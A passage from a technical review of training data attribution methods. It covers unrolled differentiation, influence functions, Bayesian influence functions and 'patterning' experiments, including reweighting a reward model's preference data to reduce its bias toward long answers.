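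The response of w itself is 0.5 in one basin and −0.5 in the other, so the two cancel in the average. The disagreements in the earlier example arose because φ and ΔL both distinguished between the basins. But symmetry probably doesn't explain all the differences between real networks. Kwok and colleagues reordered the hidden units of their separated networks to match them as closely as possible, but the barriers between the networks remained. The networks' internal representations also differed more when the barriers were larger.

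Jordan found several cases where models trained with different seeds did differ in true accuracy, including short training runs, unstable fine-tuning of a large BERT model, and test data from a different distribution than the training data. The last case may apply to a team that tests its model on a kind of code that is rare in the training mix.

The training data can also affect how much results vary across seeds. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show this with models that fit a curve to a few points. Removing one point shifted the average prediction at a chosen input only modestly but sharply increased the spread of predictions across runs. They then searched MNIST for training images with the same kind of effect, and retraining without those images confirmed a large change in variance and a small change in the mean. This matters to a team that plans to train only one model, because higher variance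 makes an unusually bad run more likely even if the expected result is the same.

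## Calculating the response by differentiating through training

Unrolled differentiation calculates the retraining response by following a small change in the data through every step of a training run. It can therefore account for the starting weights, the order of the data and the length of training, whereas an influence function uses only the final weights. It also takes more computation, and for a long run even the exact derivative can be a very poor prediction of what retraining would do.

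### From one step to the next

On the mixture q_h, step k of gradient descent with learning rate η_k is

w_{k+1} = w_k − η_k[∇L(w_k) + h∇ΔL(w_k)].

Let r_k be the derivative of w_k with respect to h. The starting weights don't depend on the data, so r_0 = 0. Differentiating the update at h = 0 gives

r_{k+1} = (I − η_kH_k)r_k − η_k∇ΔL(w_k),

where H_k is the Hessian at w_k. The last term is the push from the altered data at step k. The first term carries forward the earlier pushes, which have already displaced the weights by r_k per unit of h. If the loss curves upward in the direction of that displacement, a small step partly undoes it. If the loss curves downward, the step enlarges it.

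After T steps, the total is

r_T = −Σ_s η_s(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1})∇ΔL(w_s),

and the response of an observable φ is ∇φ(w_T)ᵀr_T. The formula that Wang, Song and colleagues used for removing an example from a single step corresponds to one term of this sum. With random batches, the gradients and Hessians come from each step's batch. The derivation needs a smooth loss and fixed random choices, but the run doesn't have to converge and H doesn't have to be invertible.

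A two-step example shows why timing matters. The model has one weight w, its loss on q is λw²/2, ΔL = −w, and the learning rate is 0.1, so extra code raises the weight by 0.1 per unit of h at whichever step it appears. The table gives the weight's response after the second step.

| Curvature λ | Factor 1 − ηλ | Extra code at step 1 only | Extra code at step 2 only | Extra code at both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
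| 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| −5 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 15 | −0.5 | −0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

When λ is 15, each step overshoots the minimum, so pushing the weight up at step 1 leaves it lower after step 2. The same code therefore has opposite effects at the two steps. In a network, ∇ΔL also changes as the weights move, which is another reason the effect depends on timing.

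If the curvature, the learning rate and ∇ΔL stay constant, the sum is a geometric series:

r_T = −[I − (I − ηH)^T]H⁻¹∇ΔL.

With λ = 5, the response is 0.1 after one step, 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three, and it approaches 1/λ = 0.2. In general, if ηλ is between 0 and 2 in every direction, the power of (I − ηH) shrinks to zero and leaves −H⁻¹∇ΔL, the usual influence function. A real run first passes through regions of different curvature, but if it settles near one minimum for long enough, the later steps erase the effect of the early pushes in every curved direction, and the response approaches the same limit.

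In a direction of zero curvature, each factor is 1, so the response is the sum of all the pushes at full size, including those from early in training, when the network was very different. The response keeps growing as long as ΔL has a slope in that direction.

### Running the calculation forward or backward

A program can calculate r_k alongside w_k during training. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that this takes a fixed amount of memory however long the run is, because each step uses only the current w_k and r_k. The program does not have to build H_k because it uses only the product H_kr_k.

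One forward pass gives the response of every observable to one change in the data, but it takes more compute than an ordinary training run. A team that only wants to know the effect of adding code could retrain on the new mix instead.

The backward version is more useful when there are many possible changes. It starts from ∇φ(w_T), works back to the first step through the same factors, and at each step takes the dot product of the resulting vector with the gradient of each example in the batch. One backward pass gives the response of one observable to the weight of every training example. Measuring those responses by retraining would take a separate run for each example.

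A backward pass through training needs the weights from every step, in reverse order. Storing them for a run of 30,000 steps on a model with 86 million weights would take about 10 terabytes. REPLAY, an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), instead saves a few checkpoints and recomputes the steps between them. According to Ilyas and Engstrom, for a run of T steps it takes about T + T log T training steps, and its memory use grows only as log T.

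### SOURCE

SOURCE, which Bae, Lin and colleagues introduced in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, avoids going through every step. It divides training into a few segments and treats the average Hessian H, the average gradient g of an example m and the learning rate η as constant within each. Deleting m from a segment of K steps then moves the weights at the end of that segment by

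(1/n)(I − e^(−ηKH))H⁻¹g.

Each later segment multiplies this shift by its own e^(−ηKH). For example, in a direction of curvature 1, a later segment with ηK = 3 leaves 5 percent of the shift. Adding up the resulting shifts from all segments gives the estimated effect of deleting the example from the whole run, averaged over random batches.

SOURCE uses the training data, the learning rates and a handful of checkpoints. Bae, Lin and colleagues used six checkpoints in most experiments and three segments for ordinary training runs. With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as an influence function that uses the same approximation to the Hessian. A faster version averages the weights within each segment and takes about three times as much computation as the influence function.

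That approximation is EK-FAC, which is based on the Gauss–Newton matrix and so has no negative curvature. In SOURCE, the effect of early data can therefore fade or persist but never grow. This keeps the calculation stable, but it leaves out amplification like that in the table's row for λ = −5.

Bae, Lin and colleagues compared SOURCE with influence functions and three other methods by retraining on 100 random subsets of the data. They retrained on each subset between 5 and 100 times with different seeds and used the average as the target. SOURCE had the highest linear datamodeling score (LDS) on every task when each method used a single trained model, and on every task except CIFAR-10 when they averaged estimates over ten models. The largest model was a GPT-2 with 120 million weights. All the methods did much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example.

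SOURCE had a clearer advantage when training stopped early or had more than one stage. In one experiment, Bae, Lin and colleagues first trained a network on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then on digits rotated by 30 degrees. They asked how removing images from the first stage would affect the final network. SOURCE gave each stage its own segment, whereas influence functions had to treat the two stages as one dataset. The same problem arises when a language model is pretrained and then fine-tuned.

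### MAGIC

MAGIC, from Ilyas and Engstrom, uses REPLAY to calculate the exact derivative for a fixed seed. It needs the initial weights, the exact sequence of batches and a training program that can reproduce the run. Each test example takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a single test example, MAGIC takes less compute than EK-FAC influence functions, but its compute grows with the number of test examples while theirs stays roughly constant.

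To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data and retrained with the same seed. With 1 percent removed, the LDS was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while the other methods did no better than guessing. Those methods aim to predict the average over seeds, so this test was harder for them. But MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss almost exactly, which a high rank correlation doesn't require.

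MAGIC also needs a training procedure that is smooth in the example weights, and finding a smooth variant of a standard procedure can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the initial parameters. This excludes the effect of the data used in those steps, and Kwok and colleagues found that networks are most sensitive to small disturbances at the very start of training.

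Ilyas and Engstrom also suggest averaging over seeds to predict how a new model would behave. This would work if each prediction were perfect, including for runs that switch basins. But an average of derivatives leaves out those switches, so in the two-basin example it would give 0.5 instead of the correct 1.30.

### Methods from 2026

MAGIC's main practical limitation was the compute it needed for each test example. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this by starting each backward pass from a weighted sum of the gradients of many test examples. The pass returns the same weighted sum of their influence scores. The paper's method, SPELL, chooses a limited number of these sums and reconstructs the individual scores from them, with one forward pass for each backward pass.

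For 500 test images from CIFAR-10, SPELL achieved an LDS of 0.45 using 100 backward passes with 1 percent of the data removed, compared with 0.91 for MAGIC using all 500. For a language model with 92 million weights, fine-tuned on simple children's stories, the scores were 0.55 and 0.995. SPELL scored about half as high as MAGIC with a fifth of the backward passes, so it is better suited to surveying many test examples than to predicting any one closely.

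Most earlier formulas also assumed plain stochastic gradient descent, but language models are usually trained with AdamW, which adds momentum and rescales the step for each weight. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for AdamW and tests the formula by removing an example from the one step that used it and repeating the rest of the run. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects at the highest and lowest learning rates tested.

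| Model | Learning rate | Formula for AdamW | Formula for plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

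Using the right optimizer helps in every case, but a high learning rate still makes the predictions much worse. Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the linear approximation, which becomes less accurate with larger steps and with more steps left in the run. Their method builds on one that also approximates the Hessian, which may cause some of the error too.

*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) uses forward derivatives to predict a model's outputs after any chosen subset of the training data is deleted. Gunn proves that more computation and storage can make the error as small as desired. The proof relies on the assumption that training is stable, and the supporting experiments use only microgpt, a very small language model. Other researchers already use MAGIC to select data. *GUILD* (2026) uses it to estimate which demonstrations would most improve a policy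 that learns by imitation.

### Predicting the distribution over seeds

MAGIC describes one run, and SOURCE estimates an average. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose distributional training data attribution, which aims to predict how the whole distribution of trained networks would change. A researcher can then ask about the mean of φ, its variance, or the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one into the other.

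A researcher can estimate the distribution of final weights after deleting an example by training with several seeds, calculating the unrolled derivative for each run, and shifting each run's final weights by the derivative times 1/n. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tried this on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, removing a fixed subset of the data. The predicted networks were closer to the retrained ones than the original networks were, in both mean and Wasserstein distance.

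They also prove that unrolled derivatives approach influence functions in sufficiently long runs, without assuming that the loss is convex or has only one minimum. The theorem covers stochastic gradient descent with independently drawn batches, under these assumptions:

- The Hessian of L and the gradient of the deleted example's loss are bounded, and neither changes too abruptly as the weights move.
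- The learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum. Rates proportional to 1/k satisfy this.
- Both the weights and the response r_k stay bounded during training.
- At every local minimum, the gradient of the deleted example's loss has no component in the flat directions.
- The curvatures at the minima are either zero or above some fixed positive number.
- Gradient flow that starts near the minima converges to them quickly enough.

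Suppose a run converges to a local minimum w*. Its response, per unit of weight removed from example m, then approaches

H⁺∇ℓ_m + a component in the flat directions.

H⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts H in the curved directions and gives zero in the flat ones. The proof first shows that the continuous-time version of the recursion has this limit, then that stochastic gradient descent follows the continuous version as the learning rate shrinks. The component in the flat directions depends on the history of the run and may never converge. If the run converges to a saddle point instead of a minimum, Mlodozeniec and colleagues expect the response to diverge.

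This is a better justification for influence functions than convexity, but some of the assumptions are demanding. Real runs are finite, and r_k may grow enormously during them. The condition on flat directions can also fail, as it does for a new example in a linear regression with more weights than examples. The theorem covers only the derivative at the minimum a particular run reached, so it doesn't show that a run on noticeably different data would end nearby.

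In the concrete-strength task, the correlation between the predictions of the unrolled derivative and those of influence functions rose to about 90 percent late in training. It was higher with smaller learning rates, consistent with the theory. The gradient of φ had only a tiny component in the flat directions, so the part of the response that influence functions omit had little effect.

In a second theorem, about posteriors, Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider a distribution proportional to exp(−βL(w)), where their β plays the role of nβ, and reduce the weight of example m by a small amount ε. They ask which small displacement of the old samples, from w to w + εr(w), best reproduces the new distribution. They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence divided by β, in the limit of large β. For small enough ε, any r that equals H⁺∇ℓ_m at the global minima does at least as well as any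 other in a broad class of smooth displacements.

This theorem requires bounded derivatives, a normalizable distribution, and nonzero curvatures at the global minima that stay away from zero. It also requires ℓ_m to have the same value at every global minimum, because a small displacement can't move a sample from one basin to another. In the two-basin example, ΔL differs between the minima, so the posterior's large response comes from a transfer of probability that the theorem excludes. The theorem connects influence functions to the movement of a posterior within its basins.

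### Long runs

The products of (I − ηH) can grow exponentially. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) shows more generally that a derivative through many repeated steps explodes or vanishes depending on the eigenvalues of the matrices being multiplied. An exploding derivative may be mathematically correct, but only for changes to the data that are too small for anyone to make in practice. For larger changes, the loss after retraining changes far less than the linear formula predicts.

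Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) found this in *MathaMAGICal* when they applied MAGIC to language models learning arithmetic from scratch. In a model with 86 million weights, the backward derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent per step. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of more than 10⁵² over the full 30,518 steps. A 32-bit floating-point number can't exceed about 3 × 10³⁸, so the calculation overflowed and left 45 percent of the scores without a finite value.

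Clipping the derivative whenever it became too large made all the scores finite, but the LDS was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, neither distinguishable from chance. Stronger damping in the optimizer, intended to make training more stable, stopped the model from learning the task. The high scores from fine-tuning and a small image classifier can't be expected in every run trained from scratch.

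MAGIC worked well over short stretches of training. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues started from four checkpoints of a model with 152 million weights and attributed only the next 100 steps. The median LDS was at least 0.99 at three checkpoints and at least 0.86 at the fourth. A simple product of gradients at the starting checkpoint scored close to zero on the same tests. In the smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08 over 400 steps, but those steps also used smaller batches, so the longer run may not be the only cause.

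Even accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimizer, the correlations between rankings of the same blocks of text were between −0.01 and 0.09. A team choosing data for a new model could therefore gain almost nothing from ranking individual documents this way.

Patterns across types of data were more repeatable. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were more than twice as common among the most helpful 5 percent of blocks as in the data overall, and just as common among the most harmful 5 percent. After all the worked examples were deleted for eight epochs, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random deletions. It solved 126 after the facts were deleted.

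The four types ranked in the same order by share of extreme scores as by the effect of deletion on the loss. With four types, the two rankings would match by chance one time in 24. The worked examples also had the same format as the test problems, which probably made them especially important.

### Jumps and large changes

A derivative can also be small, and accurate for tiny changes, even when a slightly larger change would make the result jump. In the two-basin example, the gradient-flow run that starts at −0.01 eventually has a response of 0.5, even though raising h past 0.01 sends it to the other minimum. The response rises to about 38 at time 4.3, when the weight is partway to the minimum, and then falls as the weight settles. The large response during the run is therefore a warning that the run started close to the boundary, but the final derivative gives no sign of it.

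*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) makes the related point that, in networks that apply the same operation repeatedly, crossing a boundary between basins is enough to make gradients explode. Clipping such a gradient limits its size but provides no information about what lies on the other side of the boundary.

Even without a jump, the linear estimate can become less accurate as the data change grows. Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as they removed up to 20 percent of the data. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Chen and colleagues, the LDS fell from 0.91 with 1 percent removed to 0.78 with 5 percent removed. It stayed above 0.99 in their fine-tuned language model, so there is no single percentage at which the linear estimate stops working.

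These tests removed examples at random, so many of the helpful and harmful effects cancelled out. Raising the share of code changes the weight of every code example in the same direction, and their effects may add up instead. The trained network could change much more for the same total change in example weights, so a high LDS on random subsets doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction for a new data mix.

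## Tests of posterior susceptibilities against real retraining

Like unrolled derivatives, posterior susceptibilities need testing against real retraining. A prediction has the right sign if the loss falls when the susceptibility is negative and rises when it is positive. Predictions for many changes to the data have the right ranking if the changes with the largest predicted effects also have the largest measured effects. A prediction has the right size if, for example, the loss falls by about 0.003 when the predicted fall is 0.003. Researchers have tested rankings and signs, but there seems to be no published test of size in a large network.

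### Random subsets of CIFAR-10

Kreer and colleagues tested how well their Bayesian influence function (BIF) ranks the effects of changing the training set. The BIF is minus the covariance between two examples' losses. They compared it with EK-FAC influence functions and two methods that need less compute. Gradient similarity multiplies the gradients of the two examples without correcting for curvature, while TRAK uses compressed gradients with a rough curvature correction.

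They trained a ResNet-9 with about 2 million weights on CIFAR-10 for eight epochs. They chose an "attribution set" from the 47,500 training images and computed the influence of each image in it. They then drew 100 random subsets of this set, each containing a fixed share of it (10, 30, 50 or 70 percent), and trained a new network on each subset from initialization. The observables were the losses on 10,000 test images. They ran the whole experiment with five seeds and compared the methods by their linear datamodeling scores (LDS).

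The BIF and EK-FAC did about equally well. EK-FAC was slightly ahead for large attribution sets, by less than the margin of error, and the BIF was slightly ahead for small ones. Both beat gradient similarity and TRAK, although TRAK usually averages over several networks and used only one here. An earlier poster, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution*, reported a clearer advantage for EK-FAC as the amount of data grew.

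This was a cold start, but the new networks trained for only one epoch, while the network that supplied the scores trained for eight. At the listed batch size of 1,024, one epoch on half of the 47,500 images takes about 23 steps. When Kreer and colleagues varied their sampling settings, their attribution set was a tenth of the images, so a 10 percent subset had 475 images, less than half a batch. The BIF did best on small sets, where the retrained networks had hardly begun to learn, so the result may not carry over to networks trained to completion.

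The scores also varied widely between seeds, while the BIF, EK-FAC and gradient similarity stayed close to one another within each seed. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions in general miss the true effect of individual examples. Seed noise in the retrained networks could also contribute, since Kreer and colleagues trained only one network per subset.

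Their formula for the score ranks the test images against one another within each retrained network, then averages over networks, whereas the usual LDS ranks the subsets for each test image. Some images are hard for every network, so a method could score well by ranking the images by difficulty without predicting any effect of the data. If the code follows the formula, the scores can still show which method did better in this experiment, but we can't compare them with the scores of MAGIC or SOURCE.

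Kreer and colleagues expected the BIF to predict retraining if stochastic gradient training approximates sampling from a posterior. Their results are weak evidence for that hypothesis, because EK-FAC, which doesn't use a posterior, predicted retraining equally well. The leading term of the local BIF is the damped influence function, so the two methods could perform similarly whether or not training resembles Bayesian sampling.

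For some pairs of images, the methods give opposite signs. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, the BIF implied that pictures of oranges help the network recognize a lemon, while EK-FAC implied that they hurt. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be right, since oranges could help the network recognize fruit in general but make it harder to tell one fruit from another. They didn't retrain the network without the oranges, which would give one answer for a given training procedure.

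### A small language model, and the cost of larger ones

The BIF did worse on a language model. Kreer and colleagues started from a partly trained checkpoint of Pythia-14M, which has 14 million weights, and fine-tuned it on 100 random halves of a set of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences. They predicted the losses on 256 other sequences. The LDS was 0.221 for EK-FAC, 0.198 for gradient similarity and 0.110 for the BIF.

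Kreer and colleagues searched widely over sampling settings, and 0.110 was the best score they found. They attribute the low score to the difficulty of sampling in language models and expect better samplers to close the gap. Gradient similarity supports this explanation, since it did nearly twice as well without sampling or information about curvature. A long training path can't explain the low score, because one epoch on half the sequences takes only eight steps at their batch size of 256.

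The BIF is faster than EK-FAC only at larger scales. On CIFAR-10, EK-FAC was about five times faster. On the largest Pythia models tested, with up to 2.8 billion weights, the BIF was about a hundred times faster at computing the influence of 400 training sequences on 18 queries. Most of EK-FAC's time went into fitting its approximation to the inverse Hessian, which a researcher could reuse for further queries. Retraining at that scale required too much compute, so nobody knows whether the BIF's estimates were accurate. In slides for a 2026 conference, Kreer and colleagues still listed the choice of sampling settings as an open problem.

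### Solving for the data

A researcher can also use susceptibilities in reverse, by choosing a change in the model and solving for the data that should produce it. Wang and Murfet call this patterning and describe it in *Patterning*. Let χ be a matrix with a row for each observable and a column for each training example or type of data. If dh lists the changes in the weights of the data, the observables change to first order by

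dμ = χ dh,

leaving out the factor nβ. Patterning starts with a desired dμ and solves for dh. There are usually far more columns than rows, so many reweightings give the same predicted change. The pseudoinverse χ† picks the one with the smallest sum of squares:

dh = χ†dμ.

When no row is a combination of the others, χ† = χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹.

Suppose the training data consist of equal amounts of code, legal text and web pages. The table shows how two observables respond to extra weight on each source.

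| Observable | Code | Legal text | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on Python | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss on contracts | 0 | −1 | 1 |

To lower the Python loss by 0.06 without changing the loss on contracts, the pseudoinverse raises the weight of code by 0.02 and lowers the other two weights by 0.01 each. The first row then gives −0.04 − 0.01 − 0.01 = −0.06, and the second gives 0.01 − 0.01 = 0. Lowering the loss on contracts by the same amount requires moving 0.03 of weight from web pages to legal text, a larger change because that loss responds more weakly to the data.

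When responses are very weak, the pseudoinverse produces very large reweightings and likewise amplifies errors in χ. Wang and colleagues repeat Elliott and Murfet's warning that a good estimate of χ doesn't guarantee a good estimate of χ†. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of χχᵀ before inverting it would make the calculation more stable, but the patterning experiments on reward models didn't do this.

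### Encouraging and suppressing induction heads

Wang and Murfet first tried patterning on the small language model that Baker and colleagues had studied. They used the second main pattern in its susceptibilities, which separates the induction heads from the other heads. If the target is to strengthen or weaken this pattern alone, the pseudoinverse reweights each token according to how strongly it takes part in the pattern.

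Wang and Murfet multiplied the loss on the tokens most closely tied to induction by 0, 1, 2 or 4, with smaller changes for tokens with intermediate ties. They trained four new models for each setting, 16 in total. They predicted that lower weights would delay or prevent the formation of induction heads and that higher weights would speed it up.

Both predictions were correct. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and attended more strongly to the token that had followed an earlier copy of the current one. Unaltered models typically had one induction head, sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

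Although the susceptibilities came from a finished model, they correctly indicated how to change an early stage of training in new runs. However, many of the reweighted tokens were in the repeated sequences that induction heads continue, so a person could have predicted the result without susceptibilities. Wang and Murfet didn't compare their weights with a simple rule that marks repeated pairs of tokens. The susceptibilities also required about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

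The experiment tested only the direction of the change. Wang and Murfet didn't calculate how much stronger the heads should become, and the results weren't proportional to the weights. The second pattern explained 2.96 percent of the variance in the susceptibilities of one unaltered model. It explained 0.98 percent when the weight was 0, 2.88 percent when it was 2 and 2.16 percent when it was 4. The drop at 0 fits the prediction, but by this measure the models with extra weight had no more induction structure than the unaltered one.

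### Counting or nesting parentheses

The second experiment in *Patterning* is harder to explain by common sense. Small transformers learned to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses is correctly nested, like "(())". The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but aren't nested. A network could fit the training data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by just counting. The excluded sequences show which rule it learned, because a network that only counts classifies them as nested.

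Wang and Murfet chose observables related to the local learning coefficient λ, which measures how quickly the volume of low-loss weights around a solution shrinks as the permitted loss falls. If halving the permitted excess loss halves the volume, λ is 1. If it quarters the volume, λ is 2. For two solutions A and B with the same loss, the Bayesian posterior favours the one with the lower λ, and the logarithm of the odds for A over B is approximately

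(λ_B − λ_A) ln n.

Raising λ for one solution should therefore make the other more common, if training favours the same solutions as the posterior. Wang and Murfet describe this correspondence as a hypothesis.

They measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models and compared those that counted with those that checked nesting. If the two rows of χ are uncorrelated and equally large, the pseudoinverse gives each example extra weight in proportion to the difference between its two susceptibilities. The examples with the largest differences fell into two recognizable groups:

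- "Almost nested" sequences would be correct without two extra closing parentheses at the end. More of these should raise λ for nesting and push training toward counting.
- "Almost equal" sequences have two more of one parenthesis than the other and tend to start with too many closing ones. More of these should raise λ for counting and push training toward nesting.

Wang and Murfet generated thousands of new sequences of each type and used them to replace other incorrect sequences in the training data, rather than applying the computed weights. They then trained 100 models from scratch on each dataset, one for each combination of ten seeds and ten data orders.

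| Training data | Predicted shift | Mean accuracy on the excluded sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested sequences | Toward counting | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal sequences | Toward nesting | 0.497 |

With more almost-nested sequences, all 100 models learned to count. The almost-equal sequences also shifted the models in the predicted direction, but less strongly. This is good evidence that susceptibilities can identify data that affect which solution training finds, including in new runs from random weights.

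The retraining result is weaker evidence for the theory behind the method, because the correct prediction about the retrained models rested partly on an incorrect prediction about λ for counting. In the models that Wang and Murfet checked directly, the almost-nested sequences raised λ for nesting as predicted. The almost-equal sequences were supposed to raise λ for counting but lowered it. The gap between the two solutions still moved in the desired direction because these sequences lowered λ for nesting even more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for the linear approximation.

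The posterior formula also gives extreme odds that may not match the results of training. With 200,000 training examples, a difference of 1 in λ makes one solution about 200,000 times as probable as the other. Unless the two solutions had almost equal λ on the original data, the posterior would have put nearly all its probability on one of them, but ordinary training produced both. The experiment supports using λ to predict the direction of the shift, but it doesn't show that the share of training runs reaching each solution follows the posterior odds.

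### A reward model that prefers long answers

Wang and colleagues applied patterning to a much larger model in *Patterning in Practice*. A reward model gives each answer to a prompt a score r, and developers use these scores to train chatbots. It learns from pairs in which people or other models have preferred one answer to the other. The loss on a pair is

−ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

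Reward models often learn to prefer long or heavily formatted answers because those answers win more often in the training data. RM-Bench, a test with 1,327 prompts, measures this bias by presenting the same answers in plainer and richer styles. On its Easy items the correct answer has the richer style, on Normal items the styles match, and on Hard items the wrong answer has the richer style. A model that relies on style does well on Easy items and badly on Hard ones.

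Wang and colleagues first trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, an open language model with 9 billion weights, on 74,508 preference pairs. They sampled a localized posterior around the trained reward model and estimated how its average loss on Easy, Normal and Hard items would respond to extra weight on each pair. This took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. The pseudoinverse then gave each pair the weight

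ρ_j = 1 + α(χ†dμ)_j,

where α sets the overall strength. For retraining, they started again from Gemma 2 9B, so each run repeated the reward training but not the original pretraining. They trained five seeds on the reweighted pairs and five on the original ones, for one epoch each.

The main target was dμ = (2, −1, −2) for the Easy, Normal and Hard losses, with α = 250. Accuracy on Hard items rose by 14.2 points (standard error 1.2). Overall accuracy on RM-Bench hardly changed, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points. SteerRM, a method that suppresses formatting features inside a reward model without retraining it, has a best published gain of 13.2 points on Hard items.

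### Prescribed and obtained changes

To first order, the predicted change in loss is the target dμ multiplied by αβ. The sampler used nβ = 300, so β is 300/74,508 and αβ is about 1.0. Wang and colleagues also trained five seeds with a milder setting, dμ = (4, −1, −2) and α = 100, which makes αβ about 0.4. The table compares the prescribed changes in loss with the changes in accuracy (in percentage points).

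| Items | Loss, main target | Accuracy, main target | Loss, milder setting | Accuracy, milder setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +2.0 | −14.0 ± 1.4 | +1.6 | −6.8 ± 0.8 |
| Normal | −1.0 | −1.5 ± 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 ± 0.6 |
| Hard | −2.0 | +14.2 ± 1.2 | −0.8 | +9.2 ± 0.7 |

Easy and Hard accuracy moved in the intended directions. The Normal loss was meant to fall, which would usually raise accuracy, but Normal accuracy fell slightly.

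Loss and accuracy can fall together, so this doesn't prove that the Normal loss moved the wrong way. Suppose a model scores the right answer 0.1 above the wrong one on one pair and 3 below it on another. Its average loss is 1.85 and its accuracy is 50 percent. If it then scores the right answer 0.1 below the wrong one on the first pair and 1 below it on the second, the average loss falls to 1.03 and accuracy falls to zero. Wang and colleagues report accuracies after retraining but not the losses they used to set the target, so we can't check the predicted changes directly.

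The prescribed changes were also too large to take literally. A loss can't be negative, so the Hard loss can fall by 2.0 only if it starts above 2.0. A model that rates both answers equally has a loss of 0.69, so a starting loss above 2.0 would mean that the original model was often confidently wrong.

The milder setting provides a rough test of whether the response was linear. Its target specified 80 percent of the main target's change on Easy items and 40 percent on Hard items, but the actual changes in accuracy were 49 and 65 percent of those in the main setting. The milder target also specified twice as large a change in loss on Easy items as on Hard items, yet accuracy changed more on Hard items. Converting losses to accuracies could explain part of the mismatch. Both settings may also have mostly reduced a single preference for long answers, which would shift Easy and Hard accuracy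 together whatever the exact target.

A more detailed target specified separate losses for each subject on RM-Bench. The Easy loss was to rise and the Hard loss was to fall by the same amount, with no change on Normal items.

| Subject | Prescribed change in each loss | Easy accuracy | Hard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2.1 | −2.0 ± 0.9 | +12.1 ± 1.3 |
| Code | 2.8 | −2.1 ± 2.2 | +2.1 ± 2.2 |
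| Mathematics | 1.4 | −17.2 ± 2.7 | +22.7 ± 3.9 |
| Harmful requests | 1.4 | −0.9 ± 0.3 | +0.8 ± 0.6 |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming | 1.4 | −1.7 ± 0.7 | +9.8 ± 2.7 |

All ten changes have the intended sign, although both changes for code and the Hard change for harmful requests are too small to distinguish from noise. The sizes of the changes don't follow the prescribed sizes. Mathematics moved most despite having one of the smallest prescribed changes, and code barely moved despite having the largest. The original model already handled nearly all harmful requests correctly, so it had little room to improve on them. But it got only 29.1 percent of the Hard code items right, so a lack of room can't explain the small change for code.

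### A side effect and its cause

The main target had a serious side effect. Some RM-Bench prompts sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game, and the benchmark treats a helpful reply as the right answer and a refusal as the wrong one. On the Easy versions of these items, accuracy fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by examining the weights of the 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen answer was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, and more than a quarter had negative weights. Pairs with a similar difference in length but no rejected refusal had an average weight of 0.56, so length explained only about 60 percent of the reduction.

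Wang and colleagues reset the weights of the 2,112 pairs to 1 and retrained five more seeds. The drop shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points, while the gain on Hard items stayed about the same, at 14.6 points. Under 3 percent of the training pairs therefore caused roughly two thirds of the side effect. With the more detailed target, the drop was only 1.7 points, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points.

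This is convincing evidence about which weights caused the harm. It is less informative about how well the susceptibilities predict the effects of retraining, because Wang and colleagues found the problem after retraining. They could have used the subject-by-subject susceptibilities to predict the change on these items before retraining the model with the main target. Comparing that prediction with the 44.1-point drop would have been a useful test, but they don't report this comparison.

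They also tested a simpler method by training one model on pairs reweighted only by their difference in length, with the overall scale matched to that of the patterning weights. Hard accuracy rose by 30.0 points, but Easy accuracy fell by 41.3 and RewardBench 2 accuracy by 9.4. Patterning therefore did more than penalize length. However, the comparison somewhat favors patterning, because they tuned the target and strength for patterning but not for the length rule.

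### The same weights in other models

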